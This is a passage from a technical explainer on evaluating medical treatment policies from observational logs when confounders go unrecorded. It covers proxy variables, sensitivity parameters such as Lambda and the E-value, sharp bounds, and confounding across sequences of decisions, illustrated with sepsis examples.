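*Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls* (2026) explains why this is enough. Averaging both sides over all patients gives $E[h_a(w)] = E[Y^a]$, and the left side contains only recorded variables. In the example, $h$ for treatment is 0.32 for patients who fainted and 1.02 for the rest, so the mean outcome under treatment is 0.35 × 0.32 + 0.65 × 1.02 = 0.775. $h$ can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

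The conditions are much stricter than for a test. The control action must not affect the outcome or the other control, the main action must not affect the control outcome, and only the confounder may connect the two controls after adjustment for the recorded variables. If the telephone call lowers survival by 5 points because some families ask for less intensive care, the estimated benefit of treating everyone rises from 7.5 points to 14.4. This error cannot be detected from the table, because two points always define a line. If the log distinguished between no call, one call and several calls, there would be three points, and a clear departure from the line would show that an assumption was wrong.

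The proxies also need enough detail. A yes-or-no control cannot in general correct for a confounder with three or more levels, because two numbers cannot describe the mix of three kinds of patient. Both proxies must also be closely related to the confounder. If staff had called 52% of the severe cases' families and 48% of the mild cases', the fainting rates of the two treated groups would differ by only 1.3 points. Calculating the slope requires dividing by this difference, which chance alone typically moves by about 4.5 points. Mathematicians call this an ill-posed problem, in which small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution.

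Even with good proxies, correction makes the estimate less precise. In the example with calls to 70% and 20% of families, the corrected 95% interval for "always treat" extends about 9 points either way, compared with 4 for the biased estimate. It would take many more patients in the log to show reliably that treating everyone is better.

Suitable pairs of control outcomes and control actions are hard to find. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) uses traumatic injuries as a control outcome and the number of cancer screenings as a control action. An auditor would have to defend each choice separately. Bots and colleagues add that measurement error in a control action can make the corrected estimate unreliable.

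### Proxies in sequences of decisions

Records of repeated decisions are a convenient source of proxies, because successive readings are different measurements of the same hidden condition. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, used this idea for what they believe was the first off-policy evaluation (OPE) result of its kind. In their model, the clinician acts on a hidden state $u$, while the log contains only an observation $z$ at each step. The previous and current observations serve as the two proxies.

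Their estimator replaces each ordinary importance ratio with a matrix built from the frequencies of successive observations. The calculation requires inverting the matrix $P(z_t \mid a_t, z_{t-1})$ for every action. There must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the previous observation must carry information about the current hidden state. If observations and hidden states are both binary, the chance of a high reading now must depend on whether the previous reading was high or low. The method fails if the hidden state changes completely at random from step to step, because past readings then carry no information about the current state.

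In a hospital, the most doubtful assumption is that the current observation did not directly influence the clinician, because doctors read the chart. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore propose a second model, in which clinicians may act on the recorded state and a separate observation reflects only the hidden part. Their example is a doctor's notes, which might reveal the doctor's mood and how well the patient looked. This model also needs smaller matrices, because their size only has to match the number of hidden states.

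They tested it on simulated patients, with ten million treatment histories of four steps each. As the hidden state influenced treatment and outcomes more strongly, importance weighting became more biased, until it wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctors'. The proxy estimate stayed correct. In a second environment, chosen to show the method's limits, the proxy estimates varied widely because the matrices were almost impossible to invert. In a third, importance weighting happened to be unbiased despite the confounding. The log in each environment was almost 600 times larger than the one used to develop the AI Clinician.

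Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, adapt fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) in the same way. Their $Q$ depends on the recorded situation $x$, the action $a$ and a proxy $w$ for the hidden state. Instead of fitting $Q$ by ordinary regression, they look for a function that satisfies

$$E\Bigl[Q(x_t,w_t,a_t) - r_t - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a' \mid x_{t+1})\,Q(x_{t+1},w_{t+1},a') \,\Big|\, x_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t,a_t\Bigr] = 0$$

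For continuous doses, an integral replaces the sum. The bracket contains the usual FQE error, which must average zero for every combination of the current and previous situations and actions, so the previous step serves the same purpose as the telephone call. Li and colleagues suggest the choice of doctor or hospital as a possible $w$. That would often violate their assumption that $w$ is unrelated to the action once the patient's full condition is known, because doctors and hospitals differ in how they treat similar patients.

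Simulations show the approach can work when its assumptions hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a proximal estimator using clinical observations ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases in which naive estimators fail. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bennett and Kallus evaluated a new policy in a sepsis simulator that sometimes hid whether a patient had diabetes. The true values were −2.275 for the new policy and −1.799 for the behaviour policy.

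Their estimator had 81 possible combinations of settings. One way they chose among them was to calculate all 81 estimates, discard any outside the range of rewards in the data, and take the median of the rest. An auditor with a real log would face the same choice without a true value to check the result against. The auditor should therefore report how widely the 81 estimates varied.

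## How much hidden confounding would overturn a single-decision estimate

Many logs contain no suitable pair of proxies, so an auditor can't correct the estimate for an unrecorded confounder. With sensitivity analysis, the auditor can still calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion, and then judge whether one that strong is plausible.

### From smoking to the marginal sensitivity model

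In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded with the first formal sensitivity analysis. They found that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference, which seemed unlikely (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) gives the general rule that a confounder can fully explain a risk ratio only if its own risk ratios with the exposure and with the outcome are both at least as large.

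Cornfield's calculation covered only yes-or-no outcomes and ignored chance. From 1987, Paul Rosenbaum and his co-authors removed both limitations for studies that match treated people with similar untreated people. Rosenbaum's parameter, Γ, caps how much the odds of treatment can differ between two people with the same recorded characteristics. In 2006, Zhiqiang Tan adapted the idea to weighted estimates. Tan's marginal sensitivity model compares a person's true odds of treatment with the odds predicted from their recorded characteristics.

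The same confounding has a different value in each model. In the log of 1,000 patients, the odds of treatment are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a severe case, 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a mild one, and 1 for a patient of unknown severity. Rosenbaum's parameter is the ratio of the severe odds to the mild odds, 4/0.25 = 16. Tan's parameter is 4, because the severe and mild odds each differ from 1 by a factor of 4. Some papers also write Γ for Tan's parameter, so readers need to check which parameter the symbol refers to.

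### The range for each weight

Tan's parameter, Λ, is the largest factor by which an unrecorded confounder may change the odds of an action. With $x$ and $u$ again for the recorded and unrecorded parts of the situation, the model assumes

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a \mid x,u)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a \mid x,u)]}{\pi_b(a \mid x)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a \mid x)]} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The model sets no limit on how strongly $u$ affects the outcome, and $u$ can stand for any number of variables.

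For a policy that always takes action $a$, the correct weight of a patient who received it is $1/\pi_b(a \mid x,u)$. Any probability $p$ satisfies $1/p = 1 + (1-p)/p$, so the weight is 1 plus the inverse of the odds. If the true odds can differ from the recorded odds by a factor of up to Λ in either direction, the weight must satisfy

$$1 + \frac{1}{\Lambda}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)} \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1 + \Lambda\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x)}$$

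With severity hidden, the recorded propensity is 0.5 and each weight can lie anywhere from 1 + 1/Λ to 1 + Λ. At Λ = 1, every weight is 2. The range is 1.5 to 3 at Λ = 2 and 1.25 to 5 at Λ = 4. The correct weight is 1.25 for patients who received the usual action for their severity and 5 for patients who received the unusual one.

### Simple and sharp bounds

The simple method chooses each patient's weight from within the range to make the weighted average as low or as high as possible. Zhao and colleagues made this fast to compute. For "never treat", the log has 410 untreated survivors and 90 untreated deaths. At Λ = 2, weighting survivors by 1.5 and deaths by 3 gives the lowest average, 615/885, or 0.695. Reversing the weights gives the highest, 1,230/1,365, or 0.901.

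Neither total is possible, because the untreated patients have to represent a population of exactly 1,000. Sharp bounds add this requirement and give the narrowest interval that must contain the true value, given Λ and the data.

When the log records other variables, the weights must also reproduce the size of every recorded group. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, explain why with a hidden rule that treats a third of one recorded group and two thirds of another. The rule is within the limit for Λ = 2, but it is impossible if the log shows that half of each group received treatment. Simple bounds still allow for it, so they can be far too wide. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, the sharp interval at Λ = 2 extends 0.27 either side of zero. If the recorded variable varies three times as much as the remaining noise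 in the outcome, the simple interval extends at least 0.85 either side. An auditor who used the simple interval might reject a sound estimate as fragile.

For the 1,000 patients, the sharp bounds need only a count of deaths. For "never treat" at Λ = 2:

- The highest possible number of deaths is 90 × 3 = 270, which leaves 730 survivors and a value of 0.73. Each logged survivor then has a weight of 730/410 = 1.78, which is within the range.
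- The lowest possible number of deaths is 90 × 1.5 = 135, which gives a value of 0.865. The survivors' weight is 2.11.

For "always treat", where the log has 335 survivors and 165 deaths:

- The highest number of deaths is 165 × 3 = 495, so the value is 0.505. The survivors' weight is 1.51, just inside the range.
- The lowest number is 165 × 1.5 = 247.5, so the value is about 0.753. The survivors' weight is 2.25.

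Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, give a formula for yes-or-no outcomes that leads to the same numbers. Let $\mu$ be survival among the patients who received the action. Survival among the others, had they received it too, must lie between

$$\max\{1-\Lambda(1-\mu),\ \mu/\Lambda\} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\{1-(1-\mu)/\Lambda,\ \Lambda\mu\}$$

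In other words, neither mortality nor survival can differ between the two groups by more than a factor of Λ. Mortality was 18% among the untreated, so at Λ = 2 it would have been at most 36% among the treated had they gone without treatment. The average of the two is 27%, so survival would again be at least 0.73. In a log with many recorded variables, the analyst has to estimate $\mu$ and the propensities with models. Dorn and colleagues' estimator gives valid bounds in large samples if either model is right, although the bounds may be too wide if the outcome model is wrong.

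| Λ | "Never treat" | "Always treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.775 to 0.85 | 0.588 to 0.725 |
| 1.83 | 0.745 to 0.861 | 0.533 to 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.73 to 0.865 | 0.505 to 0.753 |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.888 | 0.419 to 0.794 |
| No limit | 0.41 to 0.91 | 0.335 to 0.835 |
| True value | 0.70 | 0.775 |

### Where the conclusion changes

At Λ = 2 the two intervals overlap, so the ranking is no longer certain. Dorn and Guo prove that the worst case for one action and the best case for the other can occur together in this model. Treatment could therefore lower survival by as much as 36 percentage points or raise it by as much as about 2.

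A hospital would compare the 0.82 for "never treat" with the 0.745 of its current practice. If nobody were treated, the 90 deaths already seen among the untreated would still occur, along with at most 90Λ among the rest. Under current practice, 90 untreated and 165 treated patients died. The apparent gain from never treating can therefore disappear once Λ reaches 165/90, or about 1.83. At that value the upper bound for "always treat" also reaches 0.745, so all three policies could be equally good.

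This critical value is the ratio of the two mortality rates, 33% and 18%. Its 95% interval is about 1.46 to 2.30, so after allowing for chance, confounding of Λ = 1.46 is enough to put the gain in doubt. A larger log would narrow the interval around 1.83 but not the bounds in the table.

The actual confounding has Λ = 4, more than enough to overturn the claim for "never treat". The intervals at Λ = 4 contain both true values, but they are too wide to show that treatment saves lives. The hospital can learn from sensitivity analysis that it should not rely on the estimate, but it needs other evidence to find the better policy.

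The "no limit" row shows what can be concluded from the log without any assumption about hidden confounding. Such bounds are rarely narrow enough to settle a question unless the analyst adds another assumption. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a case from intensive care, where doctors can pass a catheter into the right side of the heart to guide treatment. Studies that assumed no hidden confounding had found that the procedure increased deaths within 30 days. Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed any amount of hidden confounding but used an instrumental variable, which influences the choice of action and affects the outcome only through that choice. They found either no effect or a protective one.

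An estimate is also more robust if the log records good predictors of the outcome, because they leave less variation for a hidden confounder to explain. Dorn and Guo give a formula for normally distributed outcomes. At Λ = 2, hidden confounding can explain away an effect of up to about 0.55 times the outcome's standard deviation after accounting for the recorded variables.

### The E-value

Λ limits only the confounder's association with the action, while the E-value also accounts for its association with the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value as the minimum strength of association, measured as a risk ratio, that a confounder would need with both the action and the outcome to explain away a result.

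The formula comes from a sharper version of Cornfield's rule. Suppose the confounder has a risk ratio of $b$ with treatment and $c$ with the outcome. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most $bc/(b+c-1)$. Setting both $b$ and $c$ to $E$, and this factor to the observed ratio $RR$, gives

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1} = RR \quad\Longrightarrow\quad E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains. In the log, the risk ratio for death with treatment is 0.33/0.18 = 1.83, so the E-value is 1.83 + √(1.83 × 0.83) = 3.07. The end of the confidence interval nearer to 1 is 1.46, which gives an E-value of 2.29.

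Severity is strong enough to overturn the estimate. Severe illness is four times as common among the treated, and it multiplies mortality by five without treatment and by eight with it. It could therefore bias the estimate by a factor of up to 4 × 8 / (4 + 8 − 1) = 2.9, well above the 1.83 needed.

One objection to the E-value is that it depends only on the risk ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders exist. A randomised trial with a ratio of 1.83 would also have an E-value of 3.07, although random assignment leaves no systematic confounding to explain the result. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, Tyler VanderWeele and Maya Mathur respond that researchers should discuss specific confounders they may have missed. They should also compare the E-value with the links between other covariates and the outcome, in their own data or in earlier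 research, and report it for the confidence interval as well as the estimate. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* likewise recommends such measures to make assumptions clearer, but notes that they do not correct the bias.

That comparison is necessary because the E-value depends on how the analyst defines the outcome. If the analyst counts survival instead of death, the risk ratio is 0.82/0.67 = 1.22 and the E-value falls from 3.07 to 1.75. The data are the same and severity still explains the result, but the risk ratio between severity and survival is also smaller, 1.8 instead of 8. Converting from an odds ratio can also change the E-value. For outcomes that occur in at least 15% of people, the tutorial approximates the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. Here that gives a risk ratio of 1.50 and an E-value of 2.36 instead of 3.07, so an analyst who has the actual risks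 should use them.

A confounder can explain the whole result with one link below 3.07 if the other is high enough. For example, a confounder that is four times as common among the treated needs to multiply mortality by only about 2.5. But a confounder with both links at 3.07 can explain the whole result only if every treated patient has it. If half of them have it, it produces a risk ratio of 1.52.

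Λ is usually more useful than the E-value for auditing a policy value because it gives an interval for the value itself, which the hospital can compare with current practice. The E-value only concerns whether an effect could be zero.

### Choosing a plausible Λ

A critical value of 1.83 means little until the auditor decides whether real confounding could be that strong. A common approach is to compare the value with the strength of the strongest recorded covariate. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of human pressure on the environment and disease in Colombia, used a related measure to compare the strength a hidden factor would need with that of the most influential confounder in the model.

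To choose a value for Λ, the auditor can leave out a recorded covariate and see how much the odds of treatment change. Suppose the log of 1,000 patients shows that 250 treated and 100 untreated patients had fainted before. The odds of treatment are 2.5 for patients who had fainted and 1 when the analyst ignores fainting, so the covariate changes the odds by a factor of 2.5. A hidden confounder of similar strength would overturn the ranking. But if the log records only sex, and half of each group are women, the factor is 1 and the auditor sees no cause for concern. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) warn that a value chosen from observational data alone can be arbitrarily far from the truth, even with unlimited data.

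Λ also describes the most extreme patient, which makes such comparisons harder. Adjusting for fainting moves the estimates slightly closer to the truth, but the actual Λ rises from 4 to 10. It rises because the 50 mild cases who fainted now have recorded odds of treatment of 2.5, while their true odds are still 0.25.

The auditor can also ask the people who made the decisions to help estimate Λ. It describes how strongly hidden information influenced their choices, which they may know better than how that information relates to outcomes. For example, the auditor could show clinicians a recorded case and ask how often they would treat such a patient if the patient looked very ill, and how often if the patient looked well. If they answered 80% and 20%, and the recorded treatment rate was 50%, Λ would be 4.

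This approach depends on clinicians' memory and self-knowledge, and they may describe the official protocol instead of what they do. A single firm rule can also make the answer useless. If they always treat patients with grey skin, the odds of treatment for those patients are infinite, and so is Λ. Some of the variation they report may also come from habits unrelated to prognosis, which would raise Λ without adding bias.

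If a randomised trial covers part of the same population, the auditor can use it to infer a lower bound on Λ. For each Λ, De Bartolomeis and colleagues use the log to calculate an interval for the average treatment effect in a population that the trial covers. The lower bound is the smallest Λ at which this interval is statistically compatible with the trial's result.

In the example, a very large trial would show that treatment raises survival by 7.5 points. The upper end of the log's interval for the effect is −0.075 + 0.09Λ − 0.165/Λ, which reaches 0.075 at Λ = 2.42. The hospital would learn that Λ is at least 2.42, which is enough confounding to overturn the claim for "never treat". This bound is below the actual value of 4 because the model allows for a confounder that predicts exactly who will die, whereas severity predicts this only roughly. A trial of 1,000 patients would lower the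 bound to about 2.0, even before the auditor allows for chance variation in the log.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, which included both a trial and an observational study of hormone replacement therapy. In the observational study, the therapy appeared to protect against heart disease and stroke, while in the trial it appeared to increase the risk of both. Much of the discrepancy came from women who had already used the therapy for years, a problem that target trial emulation is meant to avoid. In the table, the critical Λ is the smallest value at which the observational interval includes zero.

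| Outcome | Women in the observational study | Critical Λ | Lower bound from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.052 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Coronary heart disease | No earlier use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Coronary heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 |

When the lower bound exceeds the critical value, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the observational result. That happened in every row except coronary heart disease among women with no earlier use. It is also risky to treat any fixed Λ as small, because the critical values show that a change of less than 20% in the odds of treatment was enough to overturn each of these results.

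The method assumes that the treatment works equally well in the trial and in ordinary care for patients with the same recorded characteristics. If it does not, the auditor will mistake that difference for confounding. Confounding can also be much stronger among patients the trial excluded, and the method will miss biases that cancel on average. A low bound is therefore poor evidence that Λ is low.

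### Learning a policy that allows for confounding

Developers can also build a limit on confounding into the training of a policy. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, look for the policy with the best value in the worst case that Λ allows. They prove that the sharp bound for a policy is an average of the bounds for its actions. If higher outcomes are better, the worst case is

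$$V^-(\pi_e) = E\Bigl[\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)\,q^-(x,a)\Bigr]$$

where $q^-(x,a)$ is the sharp lower bound on the average outcome of action $a$ in situation $x$. An earlier method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou searches for the worst set of weights across all patients, and small errors in the propensities can change the result of that search. The new formula needs no search. Hess and colleagues also correct for errors in the estimated models, which gives their estimator the lowest possible variance in large samples.

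They first tested the method on simulated data with two treatments and one hidden yes-or-no confounder. They gave both robust methods the correct Λ and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on random treatment, so higher numbers are better.

| Actual Λ | Standard doubly robust learning | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
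| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Allowing for confounding hurt performance when there was little of it. At Λ = 2 the new method did worst of the three, but from Λ = 4 it did best. In a further test where the true Λ was 7, it still beat standard learning when the team assumed a Λ as high as 100.

The team also used the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. They then removed blood pressure from the data. With Λ set to 24, their method learned the best policy for prolonging survival.

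That setting is weak evidence of how strong the confounding was. If the four treatments were equally common and half the patients had above-average pressure, the deletions would have changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of about two at most. The team could see that 24 worked best only because the trial was randomised, which let them measure each policy's true performance. A developer with an ordinary log could not do this.

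Choosing the policy with the best worst case can also select the wrong policy. For the 1,000 patients at Λ = 2, the worst case is 0.73 for "never treat" and 0.505 for "always treat", so this rule would select "never treat", as it would at every other Λ. Hess and colleagues offer an extension that compares the new policy with an established one and accepts it only if it is better even in the worst case. At Λ = 2, the worst case for "never treat" is 1.5 points below the clinicians' 0.745, so a hospital using this version would keep its current practice.

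## Bounds when many decisions are confounded

With a single decision, confounding of Λ = 1.83 was enough to overturn the apparent advantage of "never treat". A sepsis policy can make 18 decisions for one patient, and an unrecorded reason may influence all of them. Bounds on such a policy's value depend heavily on how that reason behaves over time.

### Treatment that changes later severity

Sequences of decisions need careful adjustment even when the log records every reason for them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 1,000 patients receive treatment on day 1. By day 2, 40% of the treated patients and 80% of the untreated are severely ill. Clinicians then treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. With treatment on day 2, survival is 0.60 in severe cases and 0.95 in mild ones. Without it, survival is 0.50 in severe cases and 0.90 in mild ones.

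Severity on day 2 depends partly on the first treatment and influences the decision to give the second. Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding. The table shows three ways of comparing treatment on both days with no treatment on either day.

| Adjustment | Treat on both days | Treat on neither day | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore severity on day 2 | 0.695 | 0.70 | −0.5 points |
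| Compare patients with equal severity on day 2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8 points |
| Adjust in time order | 0.81 | 0.58 | 23 points |

Only the last row is correct. Ignoring severity leaves the second decision confounded. Comparing patients of equal severity fixes that, but the estimate then leaves out the benefit of day-1 treatment, which worked by preventing severe illness.

To adjust in time order, the analyst weights each case by 1 divided by the product of its treatment propensities, each calculated from what clinicians knew when they chose that treatment. A severe case treated on both days gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5, and a mild one gets 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10. The 96 severe survivors then count as 240 and the 57 mild survivors as 570, for a total of 810 survivors out of 1,000. If the log doesn't record severity on day 2, the analyst can calculate only the first row.

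### How small errors multiply

A patient's weight is a product of ratios, so errors in the ratios multiply. If hidden confounding can make each ratio wrong by a factor of up to Λ, the weight after $T$ decisions can be wrong by a factor of up to $\Lambda^T$. For 18 decisions, this factor is about 5.6 at Λ = 1.1 and about 1,480 at Λ = 1.5.

These figures are upper bounds, and a weight approaches them only if clinicians rarely chose the logged actions. If every recorded propensity is 0.5, the correct weight is at most $((1+\Lambda)/2)^T$ times the estimated one. That factor is 2.4 at Λ = 1.1 and 56 at Λ = 1.5.

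Namkoong and colleagues use a simple case to show how this biases an estimate. Half the patients have a good prognosis and half a poor one, and treatment has no effect on anyone. Suppose clinicians treat patients with a good prognosis 52.4% of the time at each decision and the others 47.6% of the time, so prognosis moves the odds of treatment away from even by a factor of 1.1. Among patients treated at all 18 decisions, those with a good prognosis then outnumber the rest by $1.1^{18}$, or 5.6 to 1. If every patient with a good prognosis survives and nobody else does, "always treat" appears to have a value of 0.85, although its true value is 0.50.

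The error is much smaller if the hidden condition changes at random before every decision. Suppose each decision has its own hidden condition, which is equally likely to be good or poor and accounts for one eighteenth of the outcome. The treatment at one decision then gives no information about the conditions at the others.

| Factor by which the hidden condition shifts the odds | Apparent value, new condition each time | Apparent value, same condition throughout | True value |
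|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

### One confounded decision

One way to avoid the multiplication is to assume that hidden information influenced only one decision, at a known time. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for sepsis. An emergency physician told them that the first decision to give antibiotics often depends on unrecorded factors. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. The researchers assume that after this first decision, the care team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

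Their parameter is Rosenbaum's Γ, which is roughly the square of Λ. A simple bound multiplies each patient's weighted outcome by Γ or 1/Γ, whichever is worse. Namkoong and colleagues get a narrower bound by separating the patients who received the action from those who did not. Patients who received it keep their observed outcomes. For the others, a regression predicts the worst outcome that Γ allows, using the loss

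$$\ell_\Gamma(z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Gamma\,z_-^2+z_+^2\right)$$

where $z$ is the actual outcome minus the prediction, $z_-$ is the size of a negative error and $z_+$ that of a positive one. Outcomes below the prediction count Γ times as much, which pulls the prediction down. If 82% of untreated patients survived, for example, the regression at Γ = 2 predicts that only 69.5% of the treated patients would have survived without treatment.

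The team tested this in a sepsis simulator with five decisions, where hidden illness affected only the first. They compared policies that differed in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When the true Γ was 2, antibiotics were better, but standard off-policy evaluation (OPE) exaggerated their benefit. The new bounds were narrow enough to confirm that antibiotics were better, but the simple bounds were not. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds favoured antibiotics up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for the simple bounds.

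A second simulation compared two policies for children with autism who spoke very little. One gave every child a speech device throughout. The other began with language therapy and added the device at week 12 for children who responded slowly. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced who received the device at week 12. Standard OPE ranked the second policy higher, even though the children spoke less under it and the true Γ was only 2. At Γ = 2, the lower bound for that policy showed that confounding could explain its whole apparent advantage.

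An auditor can use this method even when several decisions may be confounded. If a result fails when one decision is confounded, it would also fail if more were. A result that holds is much weaker evidence, because confounding at the other decisions could still overturn it. The method also relies on importance weights, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten decisions. Extending the method to two to five confounded decisions leads to an optimisation problem that they did not solve.

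### Confounders drawn afresh at each decision

Other methods allow every decision to be confounded but assume that, once the recorded situation is known, the hidden factor's value at one decision doesn't help predict its value at the next. A supply shock that affects oil prices might behave this way from one quarter to the next.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use this assumption for processes that run indefinitely. Like Ke and colleagues, they replace the product of weights with a ratio $w(x)$, the long-run frequency of situation $x$ under the evaluation policy divided by its frequency in the log. These ratios must satisfy

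$$w(x') = E\left[\,w(x)\,\frac{\pi_e(a \mid x)}{\pi_b(a \mid x,u)}\;\Big|\;x'\right]$$

where $x'$ is the situation that follows $x$. The propensity $\pi_b(a \mid x,u)$ is unknown, but Λ limits its range. The method searches all the permitted propensities for the ratios that give the highest and lowest long-run average reward. The resulting bounds are sharp.

That search is difficult, and exact solutions are practical only when there are few situations. Kallus and Zhou tested the method on a random walk between two states and on a grid of nine squares with hidden wind. They warn that, without the no-memory assumption, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely so for a process that never ends.

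For a limited number of decisions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou adapt fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). Let $Y$ be the usual FQE target, the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation. Their version replaces its average with

$$\alpha\,E[Y] + (1-\alpha)\,E\bigl[Y \mid Y \text{ is in its lowest } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\bigr], \qquad \alpha = \pi_b + \frac{1-\pi_b}{\Lambda}$$

where all quantities are for a given situation and action. For "never treat" at Λ = 2, with a propensity of 0.5, α is 0.75 and the lowest third of outcomes matters most. Overall survival is 0.82. The 18% of patients who died make up 54% of the lowest third, so survival there is 0.46. The result is 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.73, the same as the sharp bound for a single decision. In a sequence, the calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards, so each target already includes the worst case for everything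 that follows.

The bounds widen faster when the effects of a decision last longer. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse a simple linear system in which a parameter θ determines how much of the current state carries over to the next. If θ is between −1 and 1, disturbances fade and the largest possible error grows in proportion to the number of decisions. At 1 it grows with the square of that number, and above 1 it can grow exponentially. The error is proportional only to the logarithm of Λ, so raising Λ from 1.5 to 2.25 doubles it. In this system, lengthening the sequence can therefore increase the error more than strengthening the confounding at each step.

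They also applied the method to the MIMIC-III sepsis data, with up to 11 decisions and 25 possible actions. The reward was +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration, the version of FQE that learns a policy, produced a policy whose estimated value was strongly positive for most patients. At Λ = 2, that policy's average worst-case value was slightly below zero. A policy trained to do well in the worst case still had a positive average, but at Λ = 3 even its values were mostly negative.

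Such training did not make the recommendations clearly safer. The policy left many more patients untreated as Λ rose, and the number receiving both fluids and vasopressors rose more than tenfold between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2.5. The bias that gave "never treat" the best worst case among the 1,000 patients may explain some of this policy's recommendations against treatment.

### Why persistent confounders are harder

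The no-memory assumption rarely holds in medicine. A patient's income or undocumented chronic illness changes little between decisions, so it influences the whole course of treatment. The recorded situation then leaves out past information that helps predict the future.

An auditor can partly test the assumption that hidden factors do not persist from one decision to the next. If it holds, earlier situations and actions should not improve predictions of the next situation once the current situation and action are known. If earlier history does improve them, either a hidden factor persists or the analyst has left useful history out of the recorded situation.

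In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, David Bruns-Smith compared a bound that assumes the hidden factor does not carry over from one decision to the next with a bound from Namkoong and colleagues that allows it to persist. Only the first decision was confounded in this comparison. A useful lower bound should stay above the value of the behaviour policy.

| Test environment | Decisions | Behaviour policy (approximate) | New policy, ignoring confounding | Lower bound, no memory | Lower bound, persistence allowed |
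|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 5 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Graph | 4 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Discrete MC | 20 | −18.2 | −15.7 | −16.0 | −64.5 |
| Gridworld | 8 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

In the last two environments, the result changes from a clear improvement to inconclusive when persistence is allowed. Bruns-Smith attributes the gap to persistence, but some of it probably comes from the method. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose unless the confounded decision is the last one, and the environment with 20 decisions is well beyond the length at which they found overlap problems.

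*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows which of these difficulties more data could solve. Even when the hidden factors have no memory, two processes can produce identical logs but give the new policy values that differ by $2\varepsilon T$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of confounding, $T$ is the number of decisions, and each decision earns a reward of 0 or 1. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and 18 decisions, the two values are 1.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 18. An analyst couldn't tell the processes apart with any amount of data, and so can at best calculate bounds on the new policy's value.

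They also prove that FQE can fail badly when a hidden factor depends on the past, even if that factor doesn't influence the logged actions. In such a case Λ = 1, which in a sensitivity analysis means no hidden confounding. For example, suppose half of all patients survive only on drug A and the other half only on drug B. A coin toss chooses each patient's drug every day, and anyone who gets the wrong drug dies that day. Under a policy of always giving drug A, half the patients would survive for ten days.

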